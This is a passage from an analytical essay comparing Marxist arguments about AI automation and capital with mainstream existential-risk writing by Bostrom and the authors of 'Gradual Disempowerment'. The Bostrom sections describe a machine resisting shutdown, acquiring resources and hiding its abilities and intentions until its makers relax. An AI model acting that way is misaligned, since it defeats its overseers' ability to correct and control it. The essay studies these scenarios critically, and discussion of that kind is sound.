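Wright's taxi example relied on machines that could not notice an opportunity or learn a new job. That was a fair description in 2021, but AI has since produced excellent original work. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This is the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, which concerns the limits of efficient computation. The proofs are stronger evidence of invention than a surprising move in Go, because specialists had been unable to find one since the late 1970s.

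Mathematics is like Go in that a computer can check whether a proof is correct, but success in ordinary jobs is often less clear-cut. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas and stuck with their first attempts, and they rated their own output above better human work.

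Those failings matter for Wright's criterion because working smarter means noticing that the first attempt could be better. However, Epoch AI's tasks come from one employer with demanding standards, and many employers would accept slightly worse work at a much lower price. The main obstacle to the book's premise is now the reliability of AI models rather than their breadth. Current models are not reliable enough to take over a whole job without a person to correct them, and full automation would require that reliability in every job.

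### Who would pay the machines, and who would buy the goods

Wages are a harder problem for the authors than the technology. A company that owns a machine pays for its electricity and repairs and keeps everything the machine earns. If the company freed the machine and then hired it, the wage would have to be at least as much as those expenses, and the machine could leave for a rival. Capital as a whole might gain a new source of surplus-value, but no company would see that gain in its own accounts. The rest of the argument relies on competition, but here competition would discourage companies from freeing their machines.

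Machines might also get wages if a government granted them legal personhood, or if they refused to work as property. Wright thinks machines equal to people would probably not take orders from people. But somebody would still have to make the machines depend on selling their labour-power to survive. Renting AI by the hour is not wage labour, because the fee goes to the company that owns the AI.

Milanović asks who would buy the output if nobody earned a wage. He thinks full automation would destroy profit according to mainstream economics as well as Marx's theory, unless governments redistributed a great deal of money to people without work. But he also thinks profit could survive, because automation may increase demand for things that people do better than machines or that customers prefer to get from a person, such as nursing, coaching and live sport. Companies in the automated sector could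 then share in the surplus-value produced by this human work, because competition tends to equalise profit rates between sectors.

Suppose the automated sector spends 100 on machines and nothing on wages, while the human sector spends 20 on machines and materials and 80 on wages, and produces a surplus of 80. Together they spend 200 and produce a surplus of 80, a profit rate of 40%. If prices adjust until both sectors earn that rate, each makes a profit of 40, although nobody works in the automated sector.

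History gives some reason to doubt that machines will eliminate most jobs. Socialist Studies recalls that Jack Peel, a Common Market official, predicted in 1973 that fewer than half of people of working age would have jobs well before the end of the century. In the 1990s, about 27.8 million of a British working population of some 35 million had jobs. The site also mocks a Professor Stonier, who said in 1978 that within 30 years Britain would need no more than 10% of its labour force to supply its material needs, and it points out that unemployment never rose towards 90%. But Stonier was talking only about material needs, and people who leave factories can work in services. General AI makes this move less dependable because it could do the new jobs too. Work that customers want a person to do remains safe, but one reader of Milanović's essay doubts that children who grow up with AI-made music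 and writing will care as much whether a person made them.

Another reader answers the question about buyers with a formula from the economist Michał Kalecki. In its simplest form, where workers spend all their wages, profits equal investment plus what capitalists spend on themselves. Companies could therefore sell machines to one another and luxuries to their owners. That economy would be grim for everyone else, but it would not necessarily collapse for lack of customers. Machine workers who bought their own electricity would also add to demand, so the authors' proposal could help with both problems if anyone had a reason to pay the machines.

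### If Marx is wrong about value

*A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022), a reader's letter to Cosmonaut, repeats the economist Steve Keen's objection that it is arbitrary to say machines only pass on value. If Keen is right, an owner who spends 100 on machines, power and materials and sells the product for 120 makes an ordinary profit of 20, with no workers anywhere. The profit lasts as long as something, such as a shortage of chips, stops competitors from driving the price down to 100.

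If Marx's theory of value is wrong, people could become dispensable as workers once machines do the work more cheaply, even if no machine ever earns a wage. Marx's theory is less alarming on this point, because it implies that capital destroys its own profits if it gets rid of its workers. The argument about machine wage workers therefore matters only to people who accept that theory.

Capitalism could stop needing people as workers and still need them as owners. In Kalecki's economy, people own the companies and spend the profits. A capitalism with no people at all would need something to take over the owners' role too, and *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that automated trading already comes close. By its figures, humans carried out only 10% of share trading in 2018. But the programs that did much of the rest were trading for funds and banks, whose profits ultimately belonged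 to people.

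## How the argument compares with mainstream concern about existential risk

*Inhuman Power* describes machines that do what their owners want, whereas the best-known warning about advanced AI concerns a machine that does not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humans with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argues that humans could end up in the same position if machines became much more intelligent than humans.

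### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom expects that a machine able to understand its own workings could improve them, and that the improved version could then improve itself further. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who had already argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of the things clever people do. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If it took days rather than decades, people would have little time to correct a mistake.

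Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have sensible or kind goals. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. As Preston (2022) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in the Capitalist University*, Bostrom thinks it follows that a machine would have reason to stay switched on, keep its final goal, become more capable and acquire resources, whatever that goal was. In Bostrom's example, an AI that makes paperclips could never be completely certain that it had reached its target, so it would always have a reason to make more. It could cause human extinction without any hostility to human beings, because people might try to stop it and their bodies are material it could use.

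Bostrom calls the task of preventing this the control problem. The makers could cut the machine off from the outside world, reward it for good behaviour, limit its abilities or install tripwires that shut it down. He finds flaws in each method. For instance, a clever machine might hide its abilities and intentions until its makers became less cautious.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Davis may be right about a machine in a sealed room, but a company that puts an AI in charge of its payments and warehouses has already given it some power, and competition is one reason for companies to do so.

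### What *Inhuman Power* takes from Bostrom

Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors use some of Bostrom's terms, including "superintelligence". Kjøsen also borrows his idea of "cognitive superpowers", abilities such as strategy or persuasion in which a machine might far outdo people. But Kjøsen first made his argument about machine wage workers in 2013, a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, so that argument has a different origin.

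Preston offers his own, much more ambitious Marxist reading of Bostrom. He likens the runaway AI to capital, which also has to expand without limit, and calls *Superintelligence* an unwitting manual for turning AI into a new working class. One of Bostrom's control methods is to give a machine cryptographic tokens at a steady rate, which Preston compares to a wage. In support, he cites the remark in *Inhuman Power* that *Homo sapiens* may not be the only species capital can turn into proletarians. The comparison with wages is clever but a little forced, because Bostrom wants the tokens to keep a dangerous machine in check, whereas an employer pays wages to get work done.

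### An AGI that obeys its owners

Bostrom's main scenario and the Marxist one differ at almost every step:

| | *Superintelligence* | *Inhuman Power* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | A machine far more capable than people | Competition between firms, which leads them to replace people |
| Whose goals the AI serves | Its own, which may differ from what its makers intended | Its owners', which competition narrows to profit |
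| Route to harm | The machine takes control and uses the world's resources for its goal | Capital stops needing people, who lose their wages and their bargaining power |
| Remedy | Solve the control problem before building the machine | End capitalist ownership and decide collectively what AI to build |

Suppose a parcel company with 10,000 employees buys an AGI that does exactly what the directors intend. They ask it to cut costs without breaking the law or endangering anyone. It redesigns the depots, drives the vans and lists the jobs that the company no longer needs. The directors read the list, understand it and dismiss 9,900 people, and their rivals soon do the same.

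No AI in this story deceives anyone, resists correction or pursues a goal of its own. If alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, all of these systems are aligned. But if the same thing happens in every industry, employers will not want to buy most people's labour-power. On the Marxist view, success at alignment may speed this up, because companies will give more work to machines they can trust.

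A defender of mainstream alignment research could answer that unemployed people can still vote, organise and change the law, which would be impossible after extinction. This is a good answer as long as the change is reversible. But the usual definition of existential risk also includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the obedient AGI could cause that if people lost the means to reverse their position.

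Bostrom does consider this possibility. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, summarises his discussion of a world in which no single machine takes over. He assumes that cheap substitutes for human labour arrive quickly, regulation is light and the law protects property. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitute. If a machine does a clerk's work for $2 an hour, no employer will pay the clerk much more, and the clerk may be unable to live on that wage. The owners of capital receive all the income, which is enormous, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution.

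He then considers workers who are software copies of human brains, which an employer could duplicate and delete at will. He asks whether employers would own such minds as slaves or hire them as free wage labourers, the same distinction that *Inhuman Power* uses to decide whether a machine can produce surplus-value. Preston notes that Bostrom also imagines a "universal proletariat" that might not be conscious, in which case its economy could thrive with nobody left to benefit from it.

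Preston complains that Bostrom can imagine a new kind of mind only as something condemned to drudgery for a wage. That seems unfair, since Bostrom presents this future as something to avoid. That future is the closest his book comes to a capitalism without people, although he reaches it without Marx's theory of value.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from research on AI safety but come even closer to the Marxist argument. They apply the word "alignment" to economies, cultures and states as well as AI systems, and measure it by how far a system satisfies what people want. These systems stay aligned partly because people act on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about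 70%, so an economy that stopped supporting people would lose both its workers and its customers. States have likewise needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Once machines can do the work, that reason weakens. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that does not. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little need to represent its citizens. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which speeds up the change. The companies that gain from it can use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

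In the milder of two results that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on shares or government payments but no longer have much say in an economy that mostly serves AI operations. In the harsher one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable. Neither result requires an AI to rebel, and the economy might look healthy by the usual measures throughout.

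Dyer-Witheford warns that capital may become free of human beings, and Kulveit and colleagues warn of almost the same loss. But they consider today's economies and states "fairly aligned" with human interests, though not necessarily just, and want to preserve what keeps them aligned. For a Marxist, capital's need for workers is also the reason it exploits them. Both can be true, because an employer who depends on workers has a motive to exploit them and a reason to fear a strike.

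The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also applies beyond capitalism. A socialist government with machines to grow the food, staff the ministries and fight the wars would have little practical need of its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and say that aligning individual AI systems is not enough.

Owning the machines might not protect people either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) considers a future in which humans live as rentiers, contributing little to the AI economy and collecting its surplus. It argues that this would not happen by default, even if people began with all the capital and the rule of law survived. If so, the directors of the parcel company are also in danger, though later than their drivers. Marx's parenthetical remark that the inhuman power rules the capitalist too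 would then apply more literally than he intended.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include only feedback loops that make matters worse, although people who see a threat coming may organise against it. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, and he calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

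There is some evidence for Jedlička's view. Blix and Glimmer (2025) recall in *Why We Fear AI* that Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that forbids studios to replace them with AI. Dyer-Witheford also emphasizes conflict, and in the DigiLabour interview he points to technology workers' protests against military contracts and to campaigns against facial recognition. Jedlička overstates his case a little, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not simply coordinate to stop the process. They answer that the winners would use their wealth to prevent such coordination. The Hollywood writers' victory does not refute this argument, since a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers.

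### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

Blix and Glimmer take a different Marxist approach. They suspect that stories about superintelligence are often really stories about capital. They quote the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who suggested that most fears of AI are fears of how capitalism will use technology against people.

The first chapter, *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, compares the paperclip machine with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted brooms fetch water until they cause a flood. An oil company is similarly unable to stop. Its directors must pursue profit or lose their positions, so the drive for more is theirs, though it belongs to nobody in particular. The technology of an oil well makes it possible to extract oil, and the well's role as capital makes extraction compulsory. People find it hard to imagine a will that belongs to nobody, so when machines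 begin to produce language, they readily imagine a mind behind the words and attribute capital's drive to it.

Class affects what people fear. A dock worker has reason to fear that others will use the technology on him, while a billionaire is more likely to be the one using it on others. Blix and Glimmer also see some talk of extinction as advertising, because a product that might destroy humanity must be powerful, and as a way to dismiss present harms such as surveillance and discrimination.

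Their account of capital is much like the one in *Inhuman Power*. But they treat the superintelligent machine as a misleading picture of capital, whereas Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors think capital might really build such a machine.

Explaining why people fear something does not settle whether it is dangerous. Workers may fear a boiler because they distrust its owner, but the boiler may still explode. Blix and Glimmer also call machine learning a set of useful statistical tools, "hardly the stuff of nightmares", but a statistical tool can still become powerful enough to be dangerous. Villarreal (2025), in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, sees merits in the book but thinks its reliance on familiar ideas from the academic left prevents a broader discussion of AI.

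Their suspicion that warnings about extinction neglect capitalism has better support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of the big technology companies. Many treated AI as if it were a rival person. However, they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, so they missed *Gradual Disempowerment* and the large part of the debate that takes place in books and blogs.

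### Whether ending capitalism would make AI safe

A state without capitalists could also build an AI that escapes its control. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its military laboratories in Sverdlovsk. Socialist planners might tell a superintelligent system to maximise the grain harvest. If Bostrom is right about goals, that system would threaten people for the same reasons as the paperclip machine, even if the public owned the computers.

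A Marxist could reply that the Soviet Union armed itself because of its rivalry with capitalist states. This is partly right, but it shifts the blame from capitalism to rivalry in general. A revolution in one country would not end rivalry between states, and socialist states might also become rivals of one another.

The Marxists' equally awkward objection is that alignment research leaves ownership and competition as they are. If the research succeeds, whoever owns the AI has a more dependable instrument. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni find it ironic that the biggest technology companies eagerly advocate rules for "human alignment". Such rules might shield the companies from liability for disasters, and strict licensing might keep smaller rivals out. But a rule that suits a large company for these reasons can still prevent an accident.

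Political change and technical control therefore cannot replace each other. A workers' council would be in as much danger as a board of directors from a superintelligence it could not control. But technical control alone does not help people the board no longer needs.

### Basic income and communist AI

Dyer-Witheford rejects the popular proposal to respond to mass unemployment by letting AI do the work and paying everyone a universal basic income. He told DigiLabour that this would leave people "at the mercy of a capitalism now endowed with god-like powers". If a government cut the payment from $2,000 a month to $1,500, recipients could protest or vote but not strike.

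Voting may count for more than he allows. Pensioners cannot strike either, and in many countries they have defended their pensions well. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that this would last. Today's governments still depend on working citizens, and one that did not might stop respecting elections.

*Superintelligence 17* includes another proposal, to give every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18 and forbid them to sell it for a time. People would then own property and rely less on the government's generosity. The proposal answers part of Dyer-Witheford's objection but keeps production for profit, and the shares would protect people only as long as ownership still brought control.

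*Inhuman Power* calls its alternative "communist AI". In the interview, Dyer-Witheford explains that AI might help to free people if a communist society trained it, developed it and set its limits. He wants a new society to come first and decide what AI to build, unlike left accelerationists, who hope that capitalist AI will help bring about a new society. This order creates a difficulty, since companies will go on developing AI while the movement that is supposed to replace them is still forming.

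### Degrowth or communist transhumanism

The three authors differ over how much AI a communist society should want. Steinhoff and Kjøsen, on the transhumanist side, point out that transhumanism has socialist forerunners, including the Russian philosopher and physician Alexander Bogdanov and the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Steinhoff goes further and argues that Marxism is inherently transhumanist, because it does not treat nature, including human nature, as fixed. *Inhuman Power* calls on Marxists to separate transhumanism from its "blindly capitalist trajectory", but leaves open whether they should embrace the project or escape it.

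Dyer-Witheford leans towards degrowth, a movement that wants rich economies to produce and consume less for ecological reasons. He proposes to level wealth across the world, slow economic growth region by region, and put workplaces and scientific research under democratic control. He calls this a personal opinion that his co-authors have not fully endorsed. He argues that a communist society committed to endless growth would need more and more AI, partly to repair the climate damage that growth causes, and would then head towards human obsolescence by another route.

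This partly answers the Soviet example, because it treats the pursuit of growth as a cause of the danger alongside private ownership. But it also weakens the original thesis, because if a growing communist economy could make people obsolete too, capitalism is only one way to produce an inhuman power. Degrowth would also have to spread widely, since a country that slowed down alone would still face rivals with more capable machines.

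### *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*

Dyer-Witheford developed these ideas with Alessandra Mularoni, a doctoral student at Western, in *Cybernetic Circulation Complex* (2025). The title is their name for the big American technology companies, which they argue grew powerful by automating circulation (advertising, sales, logistics and finance). They propose "biocommunism" as an alternative, a form of degrowth communism in which computers help to plan production. The planning would take into account both the labour that digital networks require and their ecological footprint, and could limit growth as well as promote it.

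In *A Spectre Haunts the Planet*, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2025) still treat AGI as a possibility, but no longer as the main danger. In the preface, they call Nick Land's vision of a world under AI rule "fantastical", though they see possible components of it in satellites, brain implants and military drones. They still think that digital capitalism is becoming more autonomous from people and could threaten human existence. But they stress the ecological threat from technology companies, which are speeding up a cycle of production and consumption that damages the biosphere.

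The closing pages, on generative AI, are also cautious. The authors call it "a very big if" whether such systems might develop into some early form of machine life. They find it easier to imagine autonomous AI causing huge, inexplicable accidents, such as industrial shutdowns and security breaches, which people would come to see much as they see storms or floods. That was a reasonable guess in the early years of chatbots. After the advances of 2026, the book's caution about machine intelligence seems to have held up less well than the attention *Inhuman Power* gave to AGI in 2019.

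Sansom (2026), in *Poor Circulation*, thinks the book largely explains how the technology companies became so rich. He finds biocommunism "too neat", because the computers that allocate labour and resources could be biased. He also notes that the book sometimes blurs the difference between a company like Apple, which sells many physical products, and one like Meta, which fits the theory of circulation better.

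Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni adopt the aim of alignment in one respect. They want biocommunist AI to be "human aligned" in the sense that it must not threaten human existence. Beyond that, they would consider letting it develop without any human purpose, so that it might discover mathematics, art or philosophy of its own. This would bring back Bostrom's control problem, because the planners would have to know that a machine with its own aims was harmless, and a sufficiently clever machine could hide that it was dangerous.
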